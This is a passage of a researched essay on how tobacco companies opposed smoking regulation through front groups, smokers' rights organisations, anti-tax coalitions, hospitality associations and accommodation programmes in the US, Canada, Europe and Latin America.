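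### Why smokers were hard to organise

Elizabeth Smith and Ruth Malone reviewed about 1,100 industry documents for their 2007 study of these groups, *"We will speak as the smoker"*. They found that the companies' political portrayal of smokers conflicted with their advertising. Advertisements showed confident people who did as they pleased, like the pilots in the Camel commercial, while the smokers' rights groups described a minority that suffered discrimination and needed protection. People who smoked partly because they liked the image in the advertisements had little reason to join a group that portrayed them as victims.

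Many smokers also had mixed feelings about smoking. *Introducing oral tobacco for tobacco harm reduction*, an article on safer alternatives to cigarettes, observes that smokers usually know they are dependent but like to see themselves as free. This makes organising difficult, because people who wish they could stop are unlikely to campaign for the right to continue, and people who feel free see no need for a campaign.

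Philip Morris ran into similar trouble in Europe. Its corporate affairs plan for 1991 called creating smokers' groups there "a difficult venture", for cultural and organisational reasons. Staff were looking for individuals "likely to be active" in the Netherlands, Germany, France and Greece, and hoped to build clubs around them.

### Britain and Canada

Britain's FOREST, the Freedom Organisation for the Right to Enjoy Smoking Tobacco, was founded in 1979 and outlasted nearly all the American groups. It calls itself "the voice and friend of the smoker" and has industry support. It has been most useful to the companies as a source of quotations for the press. *Vulnerable children, stigmatised smokers*, a study of newspaper coverage of proposals to ban smoking in cars carrying children, found FOREST in 17 of the 22 articles that included criticism of the idea, and few other critics in any of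 them. A reporter on deadline who needs an opposing view will call whoever is available, and a group can fill that role with one good spokesman and hardly any members.

In 2014 FOREST started a campaign to recruit drinkers and fast-food customers to its cause. Its director, Simon Clark, argued that health campaigners would target them next. Torjesen (2014), in *Tobacco industry lobbyists adopt new aggressive tactics*, also quotes Deborah Arnott of the charity Action on Smoking and Health, who thought food and drink companies would be "crazy" to associate themselves with tobacco. Clark held that people may ignore risks to themselves as long as they do not harm others. That is a respectable position, but it supports smoking in a shared workplace only if second-hand smoke is harmless. This helps to explain why groups that spoke of freedom spent so much effort disputing the evidence that it is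 harmful.

The Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Tobacco industry front groups in Canada* quotes a report in which Philip Morris wrote that it had "orchestrated" a tour by FOREST's leader, and that the tour had led to the creation of Canada's Smokers' Freedom Society in 1986. The Canadian industry gave the society an initial $100,000. The Association campaigned against the society, but the company documents it quotes are hard to dismiss.

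The clearest case is a survey of smoke in Ottawa offices, which the society presented to the press in June 1988 as its own. A year earlier, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had written that the project "is being funded through the Smokers' Freedoms Society". He had authority to negotiate with the testing firm and expected its work to cost between $40,000 and $44,000. R.J. Reynolds and a lobbying firm were to choose the buildings, with the society's president sitting in on the meeting. The chemist and one of the company's lawyers also helped prepare the press statements. The press kit named the society and the testing firm but not the tobacco companies.

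### The case for the groups

Smokers had their own views but few ways to express them. They made up between 15 and 30 percent of adults in Europe and North America, yet *Introducing oral tobacco for tobacco harm reduction* reports that they almost never took part directly in making the policies that affected them. Other drug users, and people with diabetes or cystic fibrosis, had organisations that took part. Unions and charities also pay organisers, hand out draft letters and recruit strangers on the street. A smoker who signed a prepared letter because he agreed with it was still expressing his own opinion.

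Who funds a group also has no bearing on whether its argument is correct. The claim that bar owners should decide whether their customers may smoke has the same merits whether Philip Morris pays someone to make it or a bar owner makes it for free.

Some groups present themselves as independent of the companies. After an appeals court upheld most of the racketeering judgment against the companies, Audrey Silk, the founder of New York City Citizens Lobbying Against Smoker Harassment (C.L.A.S.H.), complained in writing that anti-tobacco campaigners and manufacturers had tossed smokers around "like poker chips". C.L.A.S.H. had written to the trial judge that nobody in the case represented smokers, who would pay for any financial penalty through higher prices. Advocates have sometimes been too quick to treat every such group as a front. A 1999 Philip Morris memo indicated that one of them, FORCES,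 did not take tobacco industry money.

These are good reasons to answer the groups' arguments on their merits. But the companies wanted legislators to believe that large numbers of smokers had organized on their own. Whether that was true depends on how the groups worked.

### Four tests of independence

It helps to ask who set a group's agenda, who paid for it, whether it could disagree with its sponsor, and what it told the public about the sponsor's role. The answers may be mixed for a single group.

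The companies largely set the agenda of the groups they created. Members of the Alliance could call a number to find out which officials to write to. When New Jersey considered a higher cigarette tax in 1996, a Ramhurst representative recruited the president of the state's smokers' rights group to write a newspaper article against it. SourceWatch's *Additional Items for Discussion* describes a list of Burson-Marsteller's ideas for how Philip Morris could use the Alliance. One was an advertising campaign to take business away from Taco Bell because the chain had voluntarily gone smoke-free, even though the Alliance said it defended business owners' right to make their own decisions. The list may never have gone beyond brainstorming, but whoever wrote it thought of the Alliance as something for Philip Morris to direct.

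The decisive financial test is whether a group can survive without its sponsor. The Alliance closed within two years of losing Philip Morris's funding, whereas a union that loses a donor still has its members' dues.

Disagreement with the companies is the hardest part to test, because smokers and cigarette makers want the same thing on most questions other than price. Smokers pay more whether a company raises its prices or the government raises the tax. Silk called the Master Settlement Agreement, which the companies had signed, a "monument" to making smokers pay. Humber's closing statement blamed only the anti-smoking movement for what smokers had endured. On this evidence C.L.A.S.H. looks more independent than the Alliance, even though Silk agreed with the companies about "light" cigarettes and second-hand smoke. She did not discuss who funded her group, so that part of the test remains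 open.

The Alliance also disclosed its funding poorly. Stauber reports that it kept the names of its corporate funders off its materials. A 1994 draft text acknowledged that a tobacco company had worked with four others "to facilitate the development" of the Alliance, but still called it an organisation "of, by and for" smokers. In 1990, when R.J. Reynolds was running smokers' groups across the country, Tobacco Institute spokeswoman Brennan Dawson had asked a reporter whether such groups would not be "viewed as an arm of the tobacco industry" if the industry funded them and brought them to Washington. Journalists exposed the connection early. The *Montreal Gazette* reported the Canadian society's funding in 1986, and the *National Journal* wrote about Burson-Marsteller's role in the Alliance in May 1994. Even so, a smoker signing a card in a Chicago bar probably did not know who was behind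 these groups.

By these tests, the Alliance was a front group that had collected many names. R.J. Reynolds's local groups are harder to classify. The company created and paid for them, but people came to the meetings every month and, in at least two towns, got something they wanted.

### What the groups achieved

Givel concluded that the Alliance's efforts to weaken tobacco rules and taxes were effective "only for some campaigns". Even its apparent successes are hard to attribute to it. In 1998 it ran ads against Senator John McCain's tobacco bill. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Ad Challenges False Tobacco Ad Campaign* (1998) described them as part of a multi-million dollar effort. The bill failed in the Senate that June, but the companies were also fighting it with their own lobbyists and advertising. R.J. Reynolds's groups likewise belonged to a broad coalition against Clinton's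 health care plan, whose outcome would have depended on many factors besides cigarettes.

Fallin and colleagues found the groups "ineffectual", particularly at stopping local smoke-free laws, where the companies needed them most. The companies phased them out in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Humber denied that anyone had beaten the Alliance and said such disputes were now settled in the courts instead of through politics. That was partly true after the lawsuits of the 1990s, but councils were still passing smoking ordinances, and a group with three million active members could still have fought them. The Alliance gave some of its remaining assets to the Center for Individual Freedom, which Humber had founded in 1998. The Center is a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that may campaign on issues and generally need not disclose its donors.

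R.J. Reynolds had started looking for other allies long before that. One of its field coordinators recalled that in about the third year the company began to emphasise coalitions, and that anti-tax groups were "a natural". Organisations such as Citizens for a Sound Economy already had staff and a cause, and they could oppose a cigarette tax without defending cigarettes.

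## How did companies oppose regulation through groups that did not mention tobacco?

Smokers' rights groups had to defend smoking, and reporters soon asked who was paying for them. Anti-tax groups spared R.J. Reynolds both problems because they opposed a tobacco tax as they would any other. According to Fallin and colleagues, one of the company's field coordinators said that "a tax is a tax is a tax to these guys". In 1990 Tim Hyde, the company's director of national field operations, proposed building coalitions around "freedom, choice and privacy". Local organisers would recruit members, and thinkers in Washington and New York would supply the arguments.

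Politicians also took such coalitions more seriously. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) explains that politicians tend to discount obviously self-interested groups, because those groups will protest regardless of what the public thinks. A list of taxpayers, shopkeepers and farmers looks more like public opinion. When Massachusetts proposed to make companies disclose the ingredients in cigarettes, Philip Morris polled the public to help it choose which other industries to draw into the dispute, according to *Hiding in the Shadows*.

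### Letting the brewers lead

In 1988 Oregon voted on a measure that would have paid for college sports by raising the beer tax from 6.4 to 18.4 cents a gallon and the cigarette tax by one cent a pack. George Minshew, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, advised the cigarette companies that they would be most effective "working behind the scenes" while the brewers campaigned publicly. The campaign's consultants agreed, warning that audiences might "tune-out" messages that represented smokers, and proposed to talk about beer.

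The Institute agreed to pay $300,000 of the campaign's $900,000 budget, and 63 percent of voters rejected the tax. In *The alcohol industry, the tobacco industry, and excise taxes in the US*, Lesch and McCambridge (2022) stress that the brewers made their own decisions. They chose the consultants, asked the Institute for money, and had much more to lose, since their tax would have nearly tripled. The campaign may not have changed many votes, because a survey in March had already found 52 percent opposed.

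The Tobacco Institute formed the Consumer Tax Alliance in 1989 and presented it as a coalition of unions and public interest groups. The Alliance ran television advertisements that opposed higher taxes on petrol, alcohol and tobacco but focused on petrol and alcohol. Its own polling suggested that the advertisements had doubled the margin of opposition, and the organisers used this result to raise more money. Congress nevertheless doubled the federal beer tax in 1990 and raised the taxes on wine and liquor.

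### Get Government Off Our Back

Two federal proposals in 1994 worried R.J. Reynolds more than a beer tax did. In February, the FDA announced a plan to regulate tobacco as a drug, and in April, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a rule on workplace smoking.

In June R.J. Reynolds ran a newspaper advertisement showing a man in front of a pickup truck, who said he was one of 45 million smokers and would "like to get the government off my back". The company warned in the advertisement that the government would go after "liquor and fast food and buttermilk" once it had dealt with cigarettes. In October Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, a public relations firm working for the company, proposed a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back, a name that adapted the slogan without mentioning smokers.

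The coalition's first known press release, that same month, listed eleven organisations in North Carolina, including two associations of tobacco growers. By early 1995 a national list of 39 members, with no obvious tobacco groups among them, had replaced it. Its members included the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Rifle Association, the Home School Legal Defense Association and Citizens for a Sound Economy. Apollonio and Bero found that at least 18 of the 39 had received tobacco money and that three more had split off from groups that had received it. They found no tobacco funding for the remaining 18, although the records are incomplete.

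Members and supporters promoted a resolution calling on elected officials to "reduce the size of government and the number of needless regulations". The coalition said in its literature that civic groups were already forming all over the country and that the movement's strength was "at the grass-roots level". It did not mention that R.J. Reynolds was paying for it. The coalition was a front group, even though many of its members were established organisations that sincerely disliked regulation.

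The coalition named March 1995 "Regulatory Revolt Month" and held rallies in 12 states, and an aeroplane towed its logo over at least one of them. R.J. Reynolds's lobbyists could now approach legislators as opponents of red tape. They recruited a Florida state senator, Mario Diaz-Balart, to speak at a rally, with "no mention of tobacco" in the discussion. Several state legislators signed the resolution. But the coalition chose to focus on rules about indoor smoking, and in April the public relations firm told R.J. Reynolds that the aim was to oppose rules that hurt the company's interests. People from member groups also signed newspaper articles that R.J. Reynolds had written.

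Apollonio and Bero's description of the coalition as "an unqualified success" is too strong, and their claim that it helped derail both federal proposals is hard to establish. The FDA went ahead with a draft rule in August 1995, after the rallies, and the Supreme Court eventually stopped it. OSHA did not drop its proposal until December 2001, almost six years after the coalition disappears from R.J. Reynolds's papers. OSHA had also received more than 115,000 comments, most of which the industry had solicited.

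The House of Representatives passed a freeze on new federal regulations in February 1995, and its wording nearly matched the coalition's resolution. But the House voted before the rallies, and Apollonio and Bero found no evidence showing whether anyone had copied the text. Lobbyists for regulated industries wrote the anti-regulatory parts of the Republican programme, so the two texts may have had a common source.

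Apollonio and Bero concede that they cannot determine from company papers and press reports how much influence the coalition had. They infer from R.J. Reynolds's spending on it that it had some value, but the company had also spent heavily on smokers' groups that achieved little. There is much better evidence that the coalition hid its sponsor. Its first press release contained an obvious clue, yet neither reporters nor health groups seem to have asked how an unknown organisation could afford so many rallies. Apollonio and Bero found no published mention of the tobacco connection before 2002.

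### Citizens for a Sound Economy

Citizens for a Sound Economy, a think tank, existed before the coalition and outlived it. It took at least $5.3 million from tobacco companies, most of it from Philip Morris, which gave $250,000 a year in the early 1990s to start six state chapters. Philip Morris put the think tank in "Category A", the class of policy groups important enough to have a senior manager assigned to them. In 1999, when someone at Philip Morris asked whether the think tank was worth the money, a vice president listed its recent work, including several thousand calls to Congress against the government's planned lawsuit.

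Philip Morris wanted to stop the cigarette tax in President Clinton's health plan, and decided to work "behind the scenes to oppose the Clinton package as a whole". It gave the think tank Citizens for a Sound Economy $400,000 for a grassroots campaign aimed at undecided Democrats on a key House committee. The think tank organised local events, appeared in the media and coordinated protests at town hall meetings, where people would have heard about government medicine rather than cigarettes.

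Historians disagree about whether this helped defeat the plan. Tesler and Malone argued in 2010 that the industry played a significant part. Givel compared company papers with White House papers in *Impact of tobacco industry and other corporations in the defeat* (2017) and concluded that the industry played none. By July 1994 it had accepted a compromise of 45 cents a pack, phased in over five years. The bill died that September because of competing bills, lack of time and opposition from other businesses.

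Givel's conclusion goes a little too far. He quotes an August 1994 presentation to the Philip Morris board, in which staff claimed that grassroots efforts had "deadlocked key Committees" and forced Congress to retreat. The staff had good reason to boast to the board, but an early delay could have hurt the bill even if the companies later stopped fighting it. The companies seem more likely to have helped shrink the tax than to have killed the plan.

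The campaign against the FDA used arguments even further removed from smoking. A draft Philip Morris plan of October 1995 aimed to persuade moderates in Congress that the agency was failing at its "core mission", so that they could vote to take away its power over tobacco. Under the plan, Citizens for a Sound Economy and another think tank would help direct a "broad non-tobacco-based attack". Throughout that year, Citizens for a Sound Economy ran "Death by Regulation" radio advertisements, which accused the agency of letting patients die by approving medicines too slowly. It also opposed money for a new FDA building and worked with a congressman, a former fellow of the think tank, to freeze the commissioner's office budget.

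Much of this work came before the October draft, so Philip Morris may not have originated it. Drug companies also funded the think tank and had their own reasons to want faster approvals. The complaint about slow approvals deserved an answer regardless of who paid for the advertisements, but listeners could not have known that a cigarette company hoped to benefit.

### Did tobacco companies help to create the Tea Party?

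The Tea Party, a movement for lower taxes and smaller government, became prominent in 2009. Fallin and colleagues argue that tobacco companies and other corporations had already spent decades helping to build it.

There is good evidence of continuity between Citizens for a Sound Economy and the Tea Party. In 2003 and 2004 the think tank split into Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks, which provided training and materials for the first Tea Party events. Senior staff moved to both successors. Matt Kibbe, a former vice president of the think tank, became president of FreedomWorks. Hyde, who had proposed a "movement" in 1990, later helped lead a consulting firm that worked for both organisations.

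The imagery was also similar. In 1992 Gary Auxier, who later worked for the National Smokers Alliance, proposed a campaign against excise taxes with the theme "The New Boston Tea Party", including petitions, lapel buttons and perhaps costumes. Citizens for a Sound Economy started a "US Tea Party" website in 2002. The slogans are the weakest of these links because the Boston Tea Party is an obvious reference for any American who dislikes a tax.

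Tobacco companies helped to pay for an organisation that was ready when the Tea Party protests began, but the movement might have arisen without their money. Fallin and colleagues list other causes, including the bank bailout, President Obama's stimulus and health care plans, conservative media and the Koch family's funding. The tobacco payments they counted ended in 2002, seven years before the first protests. A 2011 survey also suggests that the companies had not turned the movement's supporters against smoke-free laws. In states without such laws, 72 percent of people who identified with the Tea Party favoured them, compared with 75 percent of people who opposed the movement.

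### The American Civil Liberties Union

The companies also found an ally in the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a large civil rights organisation that had little in common with free-market think tanks. In the 1980s some employers stopped hiring smokers, including those who smoked only at home. By 1985, 15 percent of US companies allowed or required a preference for non-smoking applicants, according to *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* (van der Eijk and Glantz, 2017). The ACLU held that what employees did in their own time was a private matter.

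In 1988 Philip Morris gave the ACLU a three-year grant of $75,000 a year for a new project on civil liberties in the workplace. The project's director, Lewis Maltby, wrote that it had "worked closely" with the company's public affairs department on particular legislation. Patel and Schmidt (2017) quote his letter in *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?*. They also report that a Philip Morris lobbyist, a former speaker of the New Hampshire House, brought that state's bill protecting smokers' jobs to its sponsor. By 2015, 29 states and the District of Columbia had such laws, nearly all of them passed in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

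The payments became public in 1993 through *Allies*, a critical report by former Washington Post journalist Morton Mintz. The Texas Observer (1993) put Philip Morris's contributions at $500,000 between 1987 and 1992. According to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Full Disclosure Urged for ACLU's Ties With Tobacco Firms*, Mintz later reported that Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds had given more than $1 million in total, most of it earmarked for the workplace project.

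John Fahs, a former ACLU employee, alleged that this was a direct exchange of work for money. A spokesman had already told the Christian Science Monitor that the ACLU was "not for sale", and the organisation rejected Fahs's charge in Nieman Reports' *Tobacco and the American Civil Liberties Union*. Philip Morris's 1990 grant was less than half of one percent of the ACLU's revenue, which makes it seem less likely that the ACLU would abandon a principle for it. But Fahs claimed that tobacco money made up more than 90 percent of the workplace project's budget, according to Nieman Reports' *The ACLU and the Tobacco Companies*.

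Both figures could be right, in which case the money probably did not change what the ACLU believed but did affect how much work it did to advance those beliefs. Mintz complained in The Progressive that the same project did nothing to protect non-smokers from smoke at work, a cause no cigarette company would have funded.

Patel and Schmidt question the lobbyists' motives but support laws that protect smokers, because refusing to hire smokers hurts people who already have few opportunities. About 45 percent of unemployed Americans smoked, compared with 28 percent of those working full time. An ally with its own principles, such as the ACLU, is so useful to a company because exposing the company's payments does not answer the ally's argument.

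The Tobacco Institute worked with civil rights groups to stop the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 from excluding smokers. Its lawyers favoured calling smoking a "perceived" disability, so that the companies would not have to admit that nicotine was addictive. Van der Eijk and Glantz found that the lawyers doubted courts would accept this argument, but that the Institute still paid a lawyer to give seminars encouraging employers to believe it.

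### Proposition 188

Philip Morris could not avoid mentioning smoking in its California proposal, so it presented the proposal as a restriction on smoking. By 1993, local laws required entirely smoke-free workplaces for nearly two-thirds of the state's workers. The company wanted preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from passing their own, often stricter, rules. In January 1994, Ellen Merlo, a Philip Morris vice president, told the company's president that three "independent" business or association members would file a ballot initiative. The company and a group of restaurant owners submitted it that month.

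The measure opened with broad bans on smoking and put the exceptions near the end. The clause overriding local laws was on the last line of page 9. Glantz and Balbach calculate that the measure would have overturned 85 local laws requiring smoke-free workplaces and 96 requiring smoke-free restaurants.

Hyde, at R.J. Reynolds, thought the initiative was "a bad approach". He expected opponents to campaign against out-of-state tobacco companies and warned that a defeat would make it harder for legislators to resist smoking bans. Philip Morris went ahead through a committee called Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. Callers asked voters whether they would support a uniform state law restricting smoking, and those who said yes received a petition in the post. A leaflet sent with it described the measure as stricter than 90 percent of local ordinances. The state's Legislative Analyst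 later concluded that it was weaker than the protection most Californians already had.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tobacco Industry Backs California Smoking Bill* reported in May that some signers complained the petition had misled them. The acting secretary of state, Tony Miller, wanted to survey a sample of signers for evidence of fraud, but a court blocked the survey on privacy grounds. The committee had submitted 607,000 signatures when it needed 385,000, and the measure qualified for the November ballot as Proposition 188.

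Presenting Proposition 188 as a tobacco control measure also misled the companies' natural allies. A poll for the industry in June found voters evenly split, but most supporters wanted tougher rules on smoking, while smokers and people who disliked regulation tended to be opposed. Philip Morris therefore sent separate mailings to smokers, telling them that the initiative would "preserve your right to smoke". In July the governor signed a statewide workplace smoking ban, due to take effect in January, and the initiative became the companies' last chance to replace it.

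R.J. Reynolds executives described the plan as "a kind of stealth campaign". The committee had an unlisted telephone number and refused to debate. It relied on mailings. One promised "tough statewide" restrictions and named Philip Morris only in what the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 188* called "very fine print". An independent poll in mid-July showed the measure ahead 52 to 38 percent, but by mid-September voters were evenly divided.

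Voters learned who was paying in October, when the California Wellness Foundation, a health charity, funded a $4 million advertising campaign that set out the official arguments and main donors for each side without taking a side itself. American Tobacco's analysts had predicted that even a $3 million effort to publicise the sponsors would virtually doom the measure. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, an advocacy group, also complained to the Federal Communications Commission that broadcast advertisements left out the committee's full legal name, which included Philip Morris, and many stations corrected them. California law had required the committee to register under that name, but no law had required Get Government Off Our Back to identify its sponsor.

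The companies raised $18.9 million for Proposition 188, but 71 percent of voters rejected it. Only 22 percent of those who voted no gave the tobacco sponsorship as their reason, while 38 percent wanted to protect smoke-free public places. The two reasons are hard to separate, though, because learning that Philip Morris was behind the measure gave voters good reason to suspect it would weaken those protections. Among those who voted yes, 17 percent did so because they still thought it was an anti-smoking measure.

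## Why did restaurants and bars fight smoking bans alongside cigarette makers?

Philip Morris and a group of restaurant owners submitted Proposition 188 in January 1994. By then, restaurants and bars had opposed smoking bans alongside the cigarette companies for almost seven years. Many owners expected a ban to drive away customers. The companies encouraged that fear with studies and advice, gave money to the owners' associations, and set up new associations where the existing ones would not help.

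### Beverly Hills, 1987

In 1987 Beverly Hills became the first city in California to ban smoking in its restaurants, except those in hotels. The council's first vote met little opposition, but by the second and final vote, a group called the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association was warning that restaurants would lose business. The council passed the ordinance anyway, and the association sued.

The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rejects Challenge to Beverly Hills Smoking Ban* reports that Judge Ricardo Torres cited the Surgeon General's 1986 findings on second-hand smoke and saw no reason to expect "irreparable harm" to the owners. The ban took effect the next day, 3 April. The association also argued that hotel restaurants had a monopoly on smokers because they could still serve them. In May the state Supreme Court declined to hear that complaint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court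 Declines to Review Smoking Ban in Beverly Hills* (1987).

Time's *Hands Up and Butts Out* describes restaurants that reported heavy losses almost at once. Mr. Chow, a fashionable Chinese restaurant, was down 17 percent at first and 65 percent two nights later. The Beverly Hills branch of Hamburger Hamlet lost $3,000 in sales, while the chain's business in nearby West Hollywood rose by the same amount. Joanne Le Bouvier, whose restaurant was down 45 percent, pointed out that her customers could walk to another city.

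The association then claimed that business had fallen by 30 percent across Beverly Hills. After five months the council gave way and allowed smoking sections in restaurants. *Current State of the Science* (Hobart, Shopland and colleagues, 2020) traces the 30 percent figure to guesses by restaurant owners. State sales-tax records later showed that restaurant revenue had risen by 2.4 percent. The Tobacco Institute still used the 30 percent figure in an advertisement.

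The early reports may have been accurate for the few nights and restaurants they covered, and citywide totals would not show customers moving from one restaurant to another. But if restaurants across the city had lost 30 percent of their trade, the tax records would have shown it.

SourceWatch's *Beverly Hills Restaurant Association* reproduces a 1994 statement by Barry Fogel, the association's former president and the owner of the Jacopo's restaurant group. "There was no Beverly Hills Restaurant Association before the smokefree ordinance," he said. According to Fogel, the tobacco industry organised the association and helped to pay for the lawsuit, and Tobacco Institute representatives attended some of its meetings. He said the industry also flew members by Lear jet to Rancho Mirage, another Californian city, to testify against a similar ordinance.

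Fogel had changed sides by then, having made his restaurants smoke-free in 1991 after learning that second-hand smoke caused cancer. His account gives the wrong year for the ordinance, but it matches other evidence that a public relations firm created the association for the industry. Notes from the Tobacco Institute also treat Beverly Hills as a case study and discuss the "dividends" the same strategy could bring elsewhere. The association was therefore a front group, although its president was a restaurant owner with real worries about his business.

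### Finding associations, or founding them

Philip Morris needed its customers to be able to smoke in restaurants, hotels and bowling alleys, so it worked to recruit the owners. In an internal paper, the company called the hospitality industry "our greatest potential ally" but "not necessarily a natural partner", since most of these venues did not sell its products. Owners cared about cigarettes only because some of their customers smoked. The company therefore recruited them mainly by telling them that a ban would cost them money.

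By about 2001, the companies were funding and working with more than 65 existing American hospitality groups, including state restaurant associations and the National Restaurant Association. They also created groups, such as the Sacramento Restaurant and Merchant Association and the Long Island Hospitality Coalition. In New York, their money turned a small tavern association into a lobbying force that operated under at least four names. It opposed local smoking rules and supported state preemption. The companies also used it to get around New York's disclosure rules and spending limits for lobbyists.

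Restaurant and bar associations did much of the public lobbying. In Ohio, the Licensed Beverage Association supported a bill that would have stopped every local health board from regulating smoking. In New Hampshire in 2001, the Lodging and Restaurant Association, which had received money from Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, opposed a bill to end smoking in restaurants. A legislative committee recommended the bill but then held it back. Legislators heard the case against it from hoteliers and restaurateurs rather than cigarette companies, though they may have had other reasons for holding it back.

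European associations were more embarrassed about taking the money. In 1993 Philip Morris contributed $20,000 to a policy paper by HOTREC, which lobbied European institutions for 12 national hotel and restaurant associations. The paper had a section on smoking in public places, and Philip Morris planned to include studies showing that smoking rules raised costs. HOTREC and its members did not want a public connection with a tobacco company, so they suggested that Philip Morris either keep its name off the materials or give the money through its food business, Kraft Jacobs Suchard. This suited Philip Morris, which wanted HOTREC to look independent. By 1996 the company was planning to create national hospitality associations in countries that had none.

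Not every restaurant group hid its ties to the tobacco industry. Restaurants for a Sensible Voluntary Policy (RSVP) led the opposition to a proposed restaurant smoking ban in Los Angeles, which the city council voted down in the autumn of 1990. RSVP's head, Rudy Cole, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the group received tobacco industry support and that he would like "more money from them, not less". The Beverly Hills Restaurant Association reappeared in 2007 to oppose a ban on smoking in restaurants' outdoor areas, and SourceWatch traced its telephone number to Cole's home.

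Other owners, in a coalition of Los Angeles hotels and restaurants, told reporters in 1993 that they did not know how much of their support came from the tobacco industry and that it was beside the point, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). A disclosure statement later listed Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and other tobacco firms as contributors to the Hospitality Coalition that fought the city's ban. The coalition's lawyer, Dana Reed, replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Fueled Bid to Halt Smoking Ban* that "the vast majority of the contributions" came from local businessmen. That could be true even if tobacco companies gave most of the money, because many owners may have given small amounts.

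The California Restaurant Association supported a bill to ban smoking in every workplace in the state, including restaurants and bars. It wanted the same rules for all its members, and it worried that staff made ill by smoke might sue. The cigarette companies therefore lacked their obvious ally in the state where they faced the most local ordinances, which helps to explain why they created so many restaurant groups there. Some tobacco control researchers went too far when they concluded that anyone negotiating with an organised restaurant association was, with rare exceptions, really negotiating with the tobacco industry, because the California association was a very large exception. The business groups and universities that support AI companies' positions may likewise have reasons of their own.

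### How the Accommodation Program worked

Accommodation was the industry's proposal that venues use separate sections and ventilation instead of banning smoking. This was a large concession from the companies' position in 1978, when they fought the separate sections in Proposition 5. In the late 1980s the Tobacco Institute considered accepting weak restrictions of this kind in a plan called Operation Downunder. It rejected the plan because it feared drawing attention to smoking in public places and making stronger restrictions harder to resist. Philip Morris disagreed and went ahead alone in 1989.

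The company tried the idea in Pittsburgh that June, shortly after the city had restricted smoking in public places. It recruited about 100 restaurants and advertised them on 50 billboards and in almost every local publication. Each business could display a sign with the words "Smokers and Non-Smokers Welcome" and a red and green yin-yang symbol with a lit cigarette in the green half. Guy Smith, Philip Morris's vice president for corporate affairs, was pleased that the campaign had its opponents "all tied up in their underwear because it is so difficult to criticize". The trial cost between $2 million and $4 million, or $20,000 to $40,000 per restaurant. That is a lot to spend on restaurant signs, and internal documents indicate that Philip Morris mainly wanted to test whether such a campaign could make smoking more socially acceptable.

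SourceWatch's *Accommodation Program* dates the programme's start to 1994, when Philip Morris promoted it in response to a proposed smoking ban in Pennsylvania. The earlier date is probably when the trial began, and the later one when the programme launched nationally in full. Philip Morris told the press it was a "free customer service program" to help businesses deal with conflicts over smoke. Restaurants that joined received free signs and table cards, and advice on separate sections and ventilation.

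The advice gave Philip Morris a reason to visit owners and speak at their trade shows, where its representatives warned that smoking restrictions caused deep and lasting losses. These meetings, along with owners' requests for free signs, also gave the company's lobbyists contacts who could later write to a council or testify at a hearing. An internal report of June 1995 described the programme as "a link between PM and the hospitality industry" and said the relationship would matter more as legislative threats grew.

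In a speech to suppliers on 25 January 1994, Ellen Merlo of Philip Morris described the plan to bring accommodation into the hospitality industry. She also described the company's efforts to take away local governments' power to restrict smoking, according to SourceWatch's *Philip Morris Magazine 890300*. The industry had already done this in Pennsylvania, where in 1988 it persuaded legislators to amend a clean indoor air bill so that towns could not pass anything stronger (Monardi and Glantz, 1997, *Tobacco Industry Political Activity and Tobacco Control Policy Making in Pennsylvania*). Such preemption laws stopped councils from passing bans, while accommodation gave businesses an answer when customers complained.

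When residents asked for a smoke-free ordinance, restaurateurs sometimes offered the council an accommodation law instead. This "Red Light Green Light" ordinance set minimal restrictions and required a sign at the door showing whether a venue allowed smoking. Councillors could then claim to have acted without reducing anyone's exposure to smoke inside.

### Selling ventilation

Around 1997 Philip Morris began another campaign, the Places Program, to sell "ventilation solutions" to airports, shopping malls, bowling alleys and casinos. SourceWatch's *Places Program* reports that the company chose these venues because they influenced whether the public accepted smoking. Captains in each state ran local teams that lobbied the venues' operators. A separate Ventilation Program followed in 1998.

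Ventilation dilutes smoke and can make it harder to notice, but it does not remove the toxic substances, which also spread between sections that share the same air. A waiter in the smoking section breathes them for a whole shift, which a ban would prevent.

Philip Morris was careful not to claim that ventilation protected health. The website for its ventilation programme stated that the company "does not purport to address health effects attributed to environmental tobacco smoke". Owners could easily miss this disclaimer, since councils were proposing bans for health reasons. Owners who had already paid for new equipment had another reason to oppose a ban, because it would make the equipment pointless.

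### Courtesy of Choice in Latin America

Philip Morris used hotel associations to promote its accommodation program abroad. It introduced the program's international version, Courtesy of Choice, at the International Hotel Association's congress in Sydney in October 1994. Mary Pottorff, a Philip Morris manager, called the launch a success because delegates were treating it as "a hospitality initiative, not a tobacco program".

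Costa Rica was the most urgent market because a bill to end smoking in workplaces and on public transport had been before its Congress since July 1992. Spring O'Brien, the New York public relations firm that coordinated the programme, wrote that accommodation was "urgently needed" there to "offset impending legislation". The firm found a local consultant who claimed to know the president and his wife personally and thought he could influence them. In Chile, British American Tobacco ran the programme, though the national hotel and restaurant associations nominally led it. In April 1995, consultants examined the ventilation in three hotels and six restaurants in Santiago and recommended where to put the smoking areas.

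An advertising agency in Ecuador coordinated the work across the region from 1995. It aimed to protect the right of hotels and restaurants to welcome smokers and to "avoid the interference of the government". In Argentina, however, the companies promoted laws in 1992, 1994 and 1998 that would have required smoking and non-smoking areas, to try to prevent complete bans.

*The so-called "Spanish model"* (Schneider, Sebrié and Fernández, 2011) reports that Courtesy of Choice was running in 17 Latin American countries by June 1999. It also reports that Philip Morris's accommodation programmes worldwide grew from 460 sites in nine countries in 1995 to 8,357 sites in 47 countries in 1999, while their cost rose from about $1 million to $15 million. These figures don't show how many laws the programmes prevented. Philip Morris credited them with "preventing or modifying smoking restrictions", but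 the staff who ran them had an interest in saying so. In March 2006 Uruguay, one of the 17 countries, became the first country in the Americas to ban smoking in all indoor public places and workplaces.

### The Spanish model

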